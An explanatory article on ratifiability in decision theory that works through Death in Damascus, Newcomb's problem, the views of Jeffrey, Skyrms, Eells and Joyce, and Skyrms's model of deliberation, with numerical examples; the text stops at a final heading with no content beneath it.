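# Ratifiable choices and policies in decision theory and learning theory

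## Choices that carry evidence about their own results

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. In most textbook problems, such as those about bets, investments and the weather, choosing an option gives the agent no new evidence about the state of the world. In a smaller class of problems it does, and the best known of these is Death in Damascus. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says he will come for the man the next day. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him and explains that he was surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

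The story is centuries old, and the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper brought it into decision theory in 1978. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt 2019) quotes the details they added. Death works from an appointment book, written weeks in advance from highly reliable predictions. The man knows that he will die if and only if the book names the city he is in. Picking either city is therefore strong evidence that Death will be there. If he leans towards Aleppo, he has reason to think that the book names Aleppo, so Damascus looks safer, but once he leans towards Damascus, Aleppo looks safer.

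The philosopher Richard Jeffrey introduced the term *ratifiable* for a choice that still looks best once the agent supposes they have made it. Neither city passes this test. If a choice fails the test, the agent loses their reasons for it as soon as they make it. Ratifiability also describes the habits on which many agents that learn by trial and error can settle.

### Acts, states and outcomes

Decision theorists describe a choice with a table. The rows are the *acts* open to the agent. The columns are the *states*, each a full description of everything that affects the result but that the agent can't influence. Each cell contains the *outcome* that its act and state together determine.

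Titelbaum's textbook chapter *Decision Theory* uses the example of an agent choosing whether to take an umbrella on a day that may be rainy or dry. Getting wet has a value of −10, carrying an umbrella on a dry day −1, and the other two outcomes 0. The agent thinks there is a 30% chance of rain. Taking the umbrella has an expected value of 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.7, and leaving it has 0.3 × (−10) + 0.7 × 0 = −3, so the agent should take it even though the day will probably be dry.

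That sum combines *probabilities*, which are the agent's own degrees of belief, with *utilities*, which measure how much the agent wants each outcome. Utilities need not be proportional to money. Someone at a bus stop on a cold night may value the first dollar far more than the second if the fare is one dollar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains how choices among lotteries can determine utilities. Suppose that a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam. Then Bangkok's utility is three-quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. If Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Bangkok is 0.75; if they are 1 and 5, Bangkok is 4. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, and only the relative distances between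 utilities matter. We can therefore set death to 0 and survival to 1 in Death in Damascus without loss of generality.

### Two ways of weighting the states

Leaving an umbrella at home neither causes rain nor gives any sign of it, so one probability of rain serves for both rows. When an act is evidence about the state, the agent has two candidates for the weights. Write *u*(A, K) for the utility of doing act A in state K, P(K) for the probability of that state, and P(K given A) for its probability on the supposition that the agent does A. The *evidential expected value* of an act is

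V(A) = Σ P(K given A) × *u*(A, K)

and its *causal expected utility* is

U(A) = Σ P(K) × *u*(A, K)

where Σ means adding up over all the states. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, sets the two formulas side by side in this way. The first comes from Jeffrey and the second from the statistician Leonard Savage, provided that the states really are beyond the agent's influence.

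V measures how good the news would be if the agent learned it was doing A. U measures how well A can be expected to turn out when each state is weighted by how likely the agent now thinks it is. According to evidential decision theory, a rational agent picks the act with the highest V; according to causal decision theory, the one with the highest U. When acts carry no evidence about states, P(K given A) equals P(K), so V and U are equal.

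### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard case in which they differ, and *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) introduced it to philosophers. A player faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take the opaque box alone, or both. A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it forecast that the player would take that box alone.

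| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick wrote only that the prediction is "almost certainly" right. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) puts the accuracy at 99%, which makes the arithmetic easy. Let dollars stand in for utilities. By the evidential rule,

V(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

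V(both boxes) = 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000

and one box wins by a wide margin. The predictor doesn't even have to be very good. With these payoffs V favours one box at any accuracy above 50.05%.

For the causal rule the player needs a probability that the million is in the box, whatever the player goes on to do. Call it *p*. Then

U(one box) = 1,000,000 × *p*

U(both boxes) = 1,001,000 × *p* + 1,000 × (1 − *p*) = 1,000,000 × *p* + 1,000

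Taking both boxes has an expected payoff exactly $1,000 higher than taking one, for every value of *p*. A player who thinks the box is equally likely to be full or empty compares $501,000 with $500,000. A player who is nearly sure it is empty compares much smaller amounts, but the difference is still $1,000.

The gap never closes because taking both boxes *dominates* taking one, meaning it has the better outcome in every state, by $1,000 in each column of the table. The causal rule gives both rows the same weights, so it can never favour a dominated act, but the evidential rule can because it can give each row different weights.

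Dominance reasoning works only when the states are outside the agent's influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who argues that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, and concludes that he shouldn't study. His argument fails because it treats passing as a state, even though studying raises his chance of passing.

Many readers of *Scientific American* thought that something like the same objection defeats the argument for taking two boxes. Nozick reviewed their letters in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, a 1974 instalment of Martin Gardner's column. The objectors held that dominance applies only when the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, and the contents of the box plainly are not. They could also redraw the table with "the prediction is correct" and "the prediction is incorrect" as its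 columns, and then neither act dominates. But correctness is not a state in the sense used here, because once the prediction has been made, the player's choice determines whether it was correct.

Nozick had considered the independence requirement and rejected it because of cases like this one. A man knows that his father was either S or T. S died in his thirties of an inherited disease and would certainly have passed it on. The gene for the disease also tends to make people scholarly. The man would somewhat prefer an academic career to professional baseball, but he reasons that becoming an academic would be a sign that S was his father, so he chooses baseball. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild". The man's choice of career is evidence about who his father was, but it doesn't change who his father was. On Nozick's view, dominance reasoning holds as long as the acts don't affect the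 states, however strong the evidence they give about them.

Nozick added that an example of this kind doesn't settle Newcomb's problem. Whatever makes the disease case clear and the box case hard might also be a reason to decide them differently. People who favour one box point out that players who take one box leave with a million dollars, while players who take both leave with a thousand. People who favour two boxes accept this, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they answer that the set-up rewards irrationality and that even the player with the million would have had $1,000 more by taking both. Of the first 148 readers who wrote in with a solution, 89 would have taken one box and 37 both. Another 13 thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent, five proposed to cheat, and four thought that the predictor could not exist without contradiction.

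The puzzle arises whenever an inferior act is correlated with a good state that it does not cause, so it does not require anyone to have uncanny powers. For example, suppose two people who think very much alike must each decide whether to cooperate, without communicating. Each person's cooperation is good evidence that the other will cooperate, but does not cause the other to do so.

### Utility in the light of a choice

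The causal ranking of the options depends on the agent's beliefs about the prediction in Death in Damascus, but not in Newcomb's problem. If the man in Damascus thinks there is a 60% chance that the book lists Damascus, Aleppo has a causal expected utility of 0.6 and Damascus 0.4, so he should ride to Aleppo. But his decision to ride is itself evidence about which city the book lists, and his 60% estimate doesn't include that evidence.

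Keeping track of this takes one more quantity, the causal expected utility of an act B in the light of the news that the agent has chosen A:

U(B given A) = Σ P(K given A) × *u*(B, K)

The probabilities of the states are those the agent would have on learning that it has chosen A, and the outcomes are those of doing B in these states. Roughly, the agent supposes that it has chosen A and asks how well B would have done instead.

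Suppose that the book is right 90% of the time, whichever city the man picks, and that he picks Damascus. In the light of that choice, he thinks it 90% likely that the book says Damascus. If it does, staying kills him and Aleppo would save him; if it says Aleppo, the reverse. So

U(Damascus given Damascus) = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1

U(Aleppo given Damascus) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

If he supposes that he is staying, leaving looks nine times as good. The case is symmetrical, so if he supposes that he is leaving, staying looks better by the same margin.

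The figure of 0.1 for Damascus is also its evidential expected value, because putting A in both places in the formula gives the formula for V. V(A) and U(A given A) are therefore always equal. The evidential rule evaluates each act on the supposition that the agent does that act, then compares the results. In Death in Damascus, both acts get 0.1, so they tie. The test for ratifiability instead compares all the acts under a single supposition about which act the agent does.

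### Mixed acts and policies

Staying and riding are *pure* acts. The man could instead toss a coin to decide where to go. This would be a *mixed* act, a choice among pure acts made by a chance device with set probabilities. Suppose that Death cannot predict the toss, and that the man, knowing he will toss, has no reason to think the book favours either city. The coin then gives him a one-half chance of survival, and so would going straight to either city. If he supposes that he will use the coin, no option looks better than using it. As Armendt notes, the 50-50 mixture is ratifiable here and neither pure act is.

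Whether the man has this option depends on how the problem is set up. In a version by the philosopher Paul Weirich, Death would know if the man tossed a coin, and would drop his other appointments to find him wherever he was. Nozick's predictor leaves the opaque box empty if he predicts that the player will choose at random. Armendt has the more general worry that adding an option to a problem and solving the enlarged problem may leave the original unsolved.

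An agent who faces many situations, or the same one repeatedly, needs a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A merchant who travels between the two cities for years might have the policy of leaving Damascus on any given morning with probability 0.3 and leaving Aleppo with probability 0.5. If there is only one situation, a policy is a pure or mixed act. The distinction between a policy and an act matters when something in the environment responds to the policy itself. A forecaster who has studied the merchant's habits may know that the probability of leaving Damascus is 0.3 without knowing whether the merchant will leave tomorrow.

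### Two meanings of regret

Philosophers and learning theorists both use the word "regret" when discussing such choices, but they mean different things by it. Philosophers mean *anticipated regret*, where the agent knows before choosing that some alternative will look better once the choice is made. The man who settles on Aleppo anticipates regret before he sets out, because he can work out that Damascus will then look better by 0.9 to 0.1. He need not feel anything, and he anticipates regret even if the book turns out to be wrong and he survives.

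In learning theory, "regret" means *cumulative regret*, the reward that a learner missed over many rounds compared with some stated alternative. The amount depends on which alternative is chosen. Suppose a player faces Newcomb's problem 100 times with a predictor who is never wrong, and takes one box every time. The player earns $100 million. With the contents of the boxes held fixed, taking both would have added $1,000 a round, so the player's regret is $100,000. But if the predictor had responded to the change of habit, the opaque box would have been empty every time and the player would have earned only $100,000 in total. Compared with that alternative, the player missed nothing.

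## Jeffrey's definition of a ratifiable act

Jeffrey introduced ratifiability to repair his own theory. The first edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1965) set out the evidential rule, which makes no mention of causes, and Jeffrey wanted to keep causes out of it. But Newcomb's problem convinced him that the act with the highest V is sometimes the wrong one. Causal decision theorists responded by replacing V with U. Jeffrey wanted to keep V and still take both boxes, and in the second edition (1983) he tried to do so by changing the point from which the agent evaluates the acts. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, quotes his slogan: "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen."

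That person knows what the decision was, and the undecided agent doesn't. While the player in Newcomb's problem is undecided, taking one box would be good news about the million. Once the player has decided, they already have whatever news the choice carries, and so have a fairly settled opinion about what is in the opaque box. Given that opinion, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one, whichever way the player decided.

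### Deciding and doing

To compare acts from this later standpoint, the agent must be able to suppose that they decide on one act and then perform another. Jeffrey therefore treated the decision and the performance as separate events. Someone may decide to confess to a crime but have a stroke before they can, or decide to keep quiet but talk under a truth drug. Changing one's mind isn't such a case, because the supposition is about the agent's final decision. An act is ratifiable in Jeffrey's sense if, supposing that the agent finally decides on it, performing it has at least as high a V as performing any alternative.

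Jeffrey's own example was a prisoner's dilemma between two people who think alike. Each can confess or stay silent, and the payoffs are years in prison, written as negative numbers.

| | Other confesses | Other stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Confess | −4 | 0 |
| Stay silent | −10 | −1 |

Confessing dominates. But if each prisoner thinks the other is 99% likely to make the same choice, then V(confess) = 0.99 × (−4) + 0.01 × 0 = −3.96 and V(silent) = 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × (−10) = −1.09, so the evidential rule favours silence.

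Now suppose that the first prisoner's decision predicts the other's behaviour, and that a slip between decision and performance predicts nothing. If the first prisoner decides to confess, the other is 99% likely to confess, whether or not the first carries out the decision. Confessing then has a V of −3.96, and staying silent has a V of 0.99 × (−10) + 0.01 × (−1) = −9.91. If the first prisoner decides to stay silent, silence has a V of −1.09 and confessing has a V of −0.04. Confessing has the higher V in both cases, so only confessing is ratifiable. This is the answer Jeffrey wanted, and he got it using only V.

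The method requires at least a small chance that the prisoner won't do what they decide. If the prisoner is certain to follow through, then "I decide to confess and stay silent" has probability zero. Calculating probabilities conditional on that event would mean dividing by zero, so the V of staying silent, given a decision to confess, is undefined. Skyrms points out that the same problem arises at the moment of choice, when the chosen act has probability 1 and the alternatives have probability 0.

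A gap between decision and performance doesn't always help. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen suggested a version in which whatever makes one prisoner slip is likely to make the other slip in the same way. The performance is then evidence about the other prisoner even when the decision is known. Whichever decision is made, actually confessing has a V of −3.96 and staying silent has a V of −1.09, so silence is the only ratifiable act. Jeffrey still thought that confessing was right, so he accepted this as a failure of his rule. Sobel doubts that the case is very plausible, since strokes and truth drugs don't usually affect two prisoners together, but he thinks that a possible case is enough to refute a general rule.

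### How Jeffrey's view changed

Jeffrey defended the rule in 1981, but by the time he was finishing the second edition, the book that introduced ratifiability to most readers, he no longer thought the rule worked everywhere. In the preface, he says that it gives the right answer in many "(alas! not all)" of the troublesome cases. Sobel believes he added that aside at the last minute.

Jeffrey recast the idea in papers of 1988 and 1993, and later gave up the assumption behind it. In his later chapter *Decision*, he argues that Newcomb problems aren't decision problems. In an ordinary decision, the probability of each act changes as the agent deliberates, while the probability of each result given the act stays the same. For example, a student's chance of passing if he studies doesn't change as he becomes surer that he will study. In a Newcomb problem, Jeffrey says, a hidden factor influences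 both the act and the state, and the stable probabilities are the ones given that factor.

His example uses a hypothesis that the statistician R. A. Fisher took seriously in the 1950s, that smoking doesn't cause lung cancer but a gene inclines people to both. Suppose that smokers with the bad form of the gene have a 90% chance of continuing to smoke and a 20% chance of cancer, and that the figures for the good form are 50% and 1%. A smoker who thinks it 30% likely that she has the bad form should put her chance of cancer at 9.3% if she continues and 2.5% if she quits. With the utilities Jeffrey chose, the V of quitting is 1.8 higher than that of continuing. If she found out which form she had, continuing would have the higher V, by 4.2 for the bad form and 4.96 for the good one, because her choice would no longer be evidence about her risk.

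So far this supports the causal answer. But in Fisher's story, her genes have already set the odds that she continues, at either nine to one or even, and she can't change them. If so, Jeffrey concludes, "there is no decision left for you to make". She can prefer to be someone who continues, but she is finding out what she will do rather than choosing it. He compares Newcomb problems to M. C. Escher's picture of an endlessly ascending staircase, where each step looks fine but the whole is impossible.

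In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, Joyce (2006) rejects both the retreat and the final position. He argues that an agent's beliefs about what they are about to do are so closely tied to the causes of the action that the agent can create new evidence about that action, which can outweigh any earlier correlation. People facing Newcomb problems can therefore see themselves as choosing freely. Joyce also finds Jeffrey's worries about ratifiability uncompelling, but adds that the arguments from ratifiability that do work presuppose causal decision theory. If that is right, Jeffrey could not have reached the causal answer without causal assumptions, as he had wanted to.

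### Skyrms's definition

Jeffrey never gave ratifiability a formal definition. The one that Skyrms gives brings the causal assumption into the open. An act A is ratifiable if, for every alternative B,

U(A given A) ≥ U(B given A)

The left side equals V(A), so the definition still uses Jeffrey's measure for the act under test, but not for its competitors. The right side doesn't require supposing that the agent does B, so the comparison makes sense even for an agent who is certain to do what they decide. Skyrms didn't claim that the definition was new. William Harper had published an equivalent one in 1984, given a reasonable reading of its conditional statements, and the economist Robert Aumann had independently reached the same notion in 1987.

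The definition needs both Jeffrey's probabilities for acts and Savage's separation of acts from states, but the two theories don't fit together as they stand. In Savage's theory, the agent has probabilities for states but not for acts, so P(K given A) doesn't exist. Jeffrey's theory gives acts probabilities but doesn't distinguish the propositions that the agent can't influence.

The separation changes the verdict. In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, someone might wrongly use "the prediction is correct" and "the prediction is incorrect" as the states. Supposing that the player takes one box, the prediction is correct with probability 0.99, and when it is correct, one box pays $1,000,000 and both boxes pay $1,000. Taking one box then has an expected payoff of $990,000, against $11,000 for taking both, so it passes the test. Taking both fails it. The formula gives the causal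 answer only after someone has judged which facts the player can't affect. Skyrms remarks that anyone who has made that judgment can find the best act more simply by maximising U. He thinks ratifiability matters mainly for the questions it opened up about equilibrium, deliberation and self-knowledge.

Shin (1991), in *A reconstruction of Jeffrey's notion of ratifiability in terms of counterfactual beliefs*, formalized the notion differently, using beliefs about what would be true if the agent acted otherwise. On that account, evidential and causal decision theory coincide only under certain restrictions on the agent's beliefs.

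### One ratifiable act, two, or none

Newcomb's problem has exactly one ratifiable act. Suppose that the player takes one box, so that the million is 99% likely to be there. Then

U(one box given one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000

U(both boxes given one box) = 0.99 × 1,001,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 991,000

and the player would do better to take both. Supposing that the player takes both, the figures are 11,000 for both boxes and 10,000 for one. A dominant act passes the test in any problem, and a dominated act always fails.

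When no act dominates, the number of ratifiable acts can be different. Skyrms describes a Nice Demon who foresees which of two acts the agent will choose and arranges the state to reward it. Act 1 yields 1 if the demon foresaw it, Act 2 yields 2 if the demon foresaw it, and a mismatch yields 0. The Mean Demon predicts equally well but punishes the act it foresaw, with a loss of 50 for Act 1 and 100 for Act 2, and a mismatch again yields 0. The agent is certain that each demon has predicted correctly.

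| Problem | Act supposed | U of that act | U of the other act | Ratifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | One box | 990,000 | 991,000 | No |
| Newcomb | Both boxes | 11,000 | 10,000 | Yes |
| Nice Demon | Act 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Nice Demon | Act 2 | 2 | 0 | Yes |
| Mean Demon | Act 1 | −50 | 0 | No |
| Mean Demon | Act 2 | −100 | 0 | No |

With the Nice Demon, both acts are ratifiable, even though Act 2 has twice the payoff of Act 1. Act 1 is ratifiable because an agent who supposes that she will choose it expects State 1, where Act 2 is worth nothing. The Mean Demon case is Death in Damascus with unequal penalties. Act 1 is not ratifiable in this case, even though the penalty is smaller when the demon foresees Act 1 than when it foresees Act 2.

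These results don't require perfect prediction. If each demon is right with probability *r*, whichever act the agent picks, then Act 1 is ratifiable against the Nice Demon when *r* ≥ 2(1 − *r*), or *r* ≥ 2/3. Against the Mean Demon the inequality is reversed, so Act 1 is ratifiable only when *r* ≤ 2/3. The threshold for Act 2 is 1/3 in both problems. When *r* > 2/3, therefore, both acts are ratifiable against the Nice Demon and neither is ratifiable against the Mean Demon.

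### What a ratifiable act guarantees

Skyrms proves one theorem in favour of ratifiability and one against the larger hope that Jeffrey attached to it.

The first covers an agent who deliberates and ends up certain of doing some act A. If A is ratifiable throughout some final stretch of the deliberation, however short, and the probabilities of the states given the acts change continuously, then A has the highest causal expected utility at the moment of choice.

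The proof is by contradiction. When the agent is certain of A, supposing A adds no information, so U(B given A) equals U(B) for every act B. If some B had a higher U than A at that moment, then U(B given A) would exceed U(A given A). Because these quantities change continuously, the same would have been true slightly earlier, so A would not have been ratifiable then, contrary to the assumption.

This justifies choosing a ratifiable act by the beliefs the agent has after choosing, not the beliefs they started with. An agent facing the Nice Demon could start out thinking that State 2 is much more likely, which makes Act 2 far better by the causal rule, and still end up choosing Act 1. The agent is then certain of State 1, so Act 1 has the highest U and the theorem is satisfied. An act can also be ratifiable when deliberation starts but not when it ends, in which case the theorem doesn't apply.

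In the second theorem, Skyrms shows that no model of deliberation that is continuous in the same sense and *coherent* can make V and U converge from every starting point, however long the agent deliberates. A model is coherent if nobody could use it to draw the agent into a set of bets that each look fair or better when the agent accepts them but together lose money whatever happens.

The counterexample is the Nice Demon again. The agent initially assigns probability 90% to Act 1 with State 1 and 10% to Act 2 with State 2, so mismatches have probability zero. Under the evidential rule, Act 1 is worth 1 and Act 2 is worth 2. Under the causal rule, Act 1 is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and Act 2 is worth 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, so the two rules favour different acts.

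Deliberation can't help, because a coherent agent can never raise the probability of a mismatch above zero. If the agent were going to raise it, a bettor could get a ticket from them for nothing that pays $1 in case of a mismatch, then sell it back later at its new price. So each act continues to guarantee its matching state, and V stays at 1 for Act 1 and 2 for Act 2 throughout deliberation. The final causal values of Act 1 and Act 2 are 1 and 0 if the agent settles on Act 1, and 0 and 2 if the agent settles on Act 2, so they don't match V in either case.

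The outcome is more damaging if the agent settles on Act 1, because the two rules then still recommend different acts. If the agent settles on Act 2, the rules assign different values to Act 1 but recommend the same act. Skyrms concedes in a note that the theorem may not be decisive, since a defender of Jeffrey's programme could say that suitably rational agents would never start with such probabilities. Someone who knows that they will maximise U must already be certain of taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so for them the Nice Demon is the harder case.

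### Knowing one's own inclinations

The philosopher Ellery Eells thought the evidential rule needed no revision, because an agent who knows their own beliefs and desires will get the causal answer from it anyway. Suppose the player in Newcomb's problem feels a tickle in one finger whenever the million is in the box. Once the player has noticed whether the tickle is there, they learn nothing more about the box from their own choice. Such tickles aren't usually available, but Eells argued that every reflective agent has a *metatickle*, which is the agent's knowledge of their own beliefs and desires.

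Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the argument in a few lines. Let C be the hidden cause that lies behind both the choice and the state, such as Fisher's gene, and let T be a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires. A rational agent acts on beliefs and desires, so C can affect the choice only by way of T:

P(A given T and C) = P(A given T and not-C)

If the agent knows T, then A is no more likely with C than without it. Independence is symmetric, so C is also no more likely given A than given not-A. The act is therefore no longer evidence about the cause, or about the state. V and U are then equal, and the player takes both boxes. Jeffrey held a similar view about the end of deliberation but, unlike Eells, he didn't rely on a common cause.

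Even if the agent knows T perfectly, the argument shows only that the *choice* carries no evidence. Van Fraassen's prisoners are a problem here too, because correlated slips can make the performance informative again. Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, reports Eells and Elliott Sober's answer that decision theory is of little use to a person who thinks slips will bring their behaviour into line with the state whatever they decide. On their view, the evidential rule goes wrong only to the extent that the agent is in this situation. Armendt replies that correlated slips can still leave the agent a good deal of control. As long as they do, the agent has something to decide, and the evidential rule gives bad advice about it.

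It is also unclear how the agent comes to know T. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, returns to an objection that Skyrms raised in the 1980s with a step-by-step model of deliberation. Taking one box has the higher V as long as it raises the probability of the million by more than 0.001, compared with taking both. An undecided player sees a much larger difference and leans towards one box. As the player becomes surer of the choice, the difference shrinks, and once it drops below 0.001, taking both boxes looks better. The player can get stuck where the difference equals 0.001, almost certain of taking one box. Huttegger avoids this by assuming that the choice stops being evidence about the million wherever deliberation comes to rest, even if the player is still undecided. In that model, the player ends up taking both boxes. Khan finds that this solution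 doesn't carry over to a version of Death in Damascus in which fleeing has a small cost, where the result can depend on exactly how the choice stops being evidence.

Sobel grants Eells that the evidence disappears but argues that the evidential rule can still lead to the wrong act. In his Popcorn Problem, a moviegoer would love some popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. She also believes that the screen flashes a message, too fast for her to notice, when and only when there is popcorn, and that she will almost certainly go to the lobby if and only if the message influences her. Sobel only ranks the outcomes, but suppose that going is worth 10 if there is popcorn and −10 if there isn't, while staying is worth −5 if there is popcorn and 0 if there isn't. If she puts the chance of popcorn at 1%, U is −9.8 for going and about 0 for staying. But going would be nearly conclusive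 evidence of popcorn. If the chance of popcorn given that she goes is 99%, V(go) = 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−10) = 9.8.

If she deliberates by the evidential rule, she leans towards going, takes her leaning as a sign that there is popcorn, and leans further. She may finish nearly certain that there is popcorn whether she goes or not. Her act is then no longer evidence about the popcorn, as Eells said, and both rules recommend going. Yet she began with good reason to think the popcorn had run out, and since then she has only done calculations.

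Sobel uses the same case against Jeffrey's version of ratifiability. If she made a final decision to stay and then found herself walking to the lobby, she could reasonably conclude that the message had influenced her. Given a decision to stay, V is therefore near 10 for going and near 0 for staying, so staying isn't ratifiable and going is. Under Skyrms's definition, however, she expects no popcorn on the supposition that she stays, so going is worth about −10. Both acts are then ratifiable, as with the Nice Demon, and she can't use the test to choose between them.

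Eells, in *The Popcorn Problem* (1989), denied that this was a genuine counterexample. One could defend his view by arguing that a moviegoer who knows that her own calculation led to her decision has no reason to attribute it to a hidden message, so she should go on thinking that there is no popcorn. The metatickle argument doesn't settle this, because it implies only that the probability of popcorn will end up the same whether she goes or stays, not what that probability will be. This gap doesn't matter in Newcomb's problem, where taking both boxes is better at any probability, but whether the moviegoer should get up depends on how probable popcorn is.

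## Deliberation as revising beliefs about one's own choice

The moviegoer in the Popcorn Problem became confident that there was popcorn because she treated each increase in her own leaning as evidence. To predict where such an agent will end up, we need a rule for how she revises her beliefs as she deliberates. Skyrms provided one in *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990). Joyce and the philosopher Frank Arntzenius later drew on it to defend causal decision theory in problems like Death in Damascus.

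### Skyrms's model

At the start, the agent has a probability for each state and a probability for each act. The probability of an act is how likely she thinks she is to end up doing it. She then repeats four steps:

1. She calculates the causal expected utility of each act from her current probabilities for the states.
2. She takes the average of these utilities, weighting each act by its current probability. Skyrms calls this average the utility of the *status quo*.
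3. She raises the probability of acts that are better than the average and lowers the probability of acts that are worse.
4. Her acts are evidence about the states, so she revises the probabilities of the states to match, and goes back to step 1.

When a round changes nothing, she has reached a *deliberational equilibrium*, or resting point.

Step 3 leaves open how far she should move each time. Skyrms requires only that she *seek the good*. She may raise the probability of an act only if it is better than average, and the total probability of the better-than-average acts must go up. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, gives a simple rule of this kind:

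p(t+1)(A) = p(t)(A) × U(t)(A) ÷ average U(t)

where t counts the rounds. If an act is 5% better than average, its probability goes up by 5% of its current value. The ratio makes no sense for negative utilities, so the agent first adds the same amount to every outcome, enough to bring the lowest up to 0. Adding more than that would make her steps smaller but wouldn't move the resting points. An act with probability 0 stays at 0, so she has to start by giving every act some chance.

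Khan uses a continuous version, in which the probability of an act rises at a rate proportional to its advantage over the alternative. In both versions, an undecided agent's probabilities can stop changing only when neither act has an advantage over the other.

### Murder Lesion

In 2007 the philosopher Andy Egan published Murder Lesion, one of several counterexamples he gave to causal decision theory. Mary is deciding whether to shoot her rival, Alfred. If she kills him, she will be much better off. If she misses, he will find out and she will be much worse off. She has trained to shoot, but she knows of a brain lesion that tends to cause both murder attempts and a shaking hand at the critical moment. Most people who shoot have the lesion, and they miss. Egan thought that Mary obviously shouldn't shoot, but that under causal decision theory she should.

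Joyce gave the story exact numbers. In Mary's population, 20% of people have the lesion. Of these, 80% shoot, and they always miss. Of the people without the lesion, 10% shoot, and they always hit. A hit is worth 10, a miss −30 and not shooting 0. Mary has no reason to think she is unusual, so at the start

P(shoot) = 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24

U(shoot) = 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2

and U(refrain) = 0. By the causal rule, shooting is better.

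However, two-thirds of the people who shoot have the lesion (0.16 out of 0.24), compared with one in 19 of those who refrain (0.04 out of 0.76). If Mary supposes that she shoots, shooting is worth 2/3 × (−30) + 1/3 × 10, or about −16.7, and she would do better to refrain. If she supposes that she refrains, shooting is worth about 7.9 and she would do better to shoot, so neither act is ratifiable.

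Using Joyce's rule, Mary adds 30 to the utility of every outcome, so shooting has utility 32 and refraining has 30. The average is 0.24 × 32 + 0.76 × 30 = 30.48, and her probability of shooting rises from 0.24 to 0.24 × 32 ÷ 30.48, or about 0.252. If the probability of the lesion given each act stays fixed, its overall probability rises from 0.2 to 0.252 × 2/3 + 0.748 × 1/19, or about 0.207, and the original utility of shooting falls from 2 to 1.71. She then repeats the calculation with the new values.

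| Round | P(shoot) | P(lesion) | U(shoot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.240 | 0.200 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.252 | 0.207 | 1.71 |
| 2 | 0.263 | 0.214 | 1.45 |
| 5 | 0.287 | 0.229 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.308 | 0.242 | 0.34 |
| Resting point | 0.321 | 0.250 | 0 |

We can also find the resting point directly. The utility of shooting is 10 − 40 × P(lesion), which equals 0 when the probability of the lesion is 0.25. If *p* is the probability of shooting, this happens when *p* × 2/3 + (1 − *p*) × 1/19 = 1/4, which gives *p* = 9/28, or about 0.32. If Mary had started out more inclined to shoot than this, shooting would have had negative utility, and her probability of shooting would have fallen to the same point.

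### Joyce's argument that the theory already requires this

Egan read causal decision theory as requiring Mary to act on her initial estimate of 2. Joyce replies that the theory has never required this, because evaluating an act is different from acting on the evaluation. He relies on two principles. According to *Current Evaluation*, an agent should always evaluate her acts by their causal expected utility given her current beliefs. According to *Full Information*, she should act on those evaluations only when her beliefs include all the freely available evidence relevant to what her acts would cause.

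Joyce compares Mary to a blackjack player who hasn't looked at her hole card, the one dealt face down. The player may correctly calculate the expected value of taking another card, given what she knows. But it would be foolish to act on that figure when she could look at the card first without losing anything.

Mary's equivalent of the hole card is her current preference for shooting. She can notice it without giving anything up, and it bears on whether she would hit Alfred, because it raises the probability that she will shoot and so the probability that she has the lesion. Once she has taken it into account, she has a new preference to notice. This continues until the resting point, the only point at which learning how good her acts look gives her no reason to change her estimate of whether she has the lesion. So Joyce thinks that causal decision theory, properly applied, tells her to wait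 until then.

In the 2009 lecture, Joyce added a condition he called *Belief in Rationality*. An agent should act on her evaluations only if they are consistent with her being confident that she will do whatever is best. Mary fails this condition everywhere except at the resting point, because shooting looks better only while she thinks she is less than 32% likely to shoot, and refraining only while she thinks she is less than 68% likely to refrain. At the resting point she meets it trivially, because both acts are best.

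According to Joyce, once Mary is there, she may shoot, refrain, or let a chance device decide. The acts are tied, so she picks one without judging it to be better. On this view, Egan was wrong to say that causal decision theory requires shooting, and wrong to say that only refraining is rational.

Many people will still feel that Mary shouldn't shoot. Armendt suggests that this intuition comes from deliberating for exactly one step. We imagine her deciding to shoot, infer that she probably has the lesion, and conclude that she should refrain. But if she takes another step, she infers from her decision to refrain that she probably doesn't have the lesion, and shooting looks better again. Egan gives no reason for stopping after the first step. This answers the claim that the intuition refutes causal decision theory, but it won't satisfy anyone who objects that Joyce's view still permits her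 to shoot.

### Acting before deliberation is over

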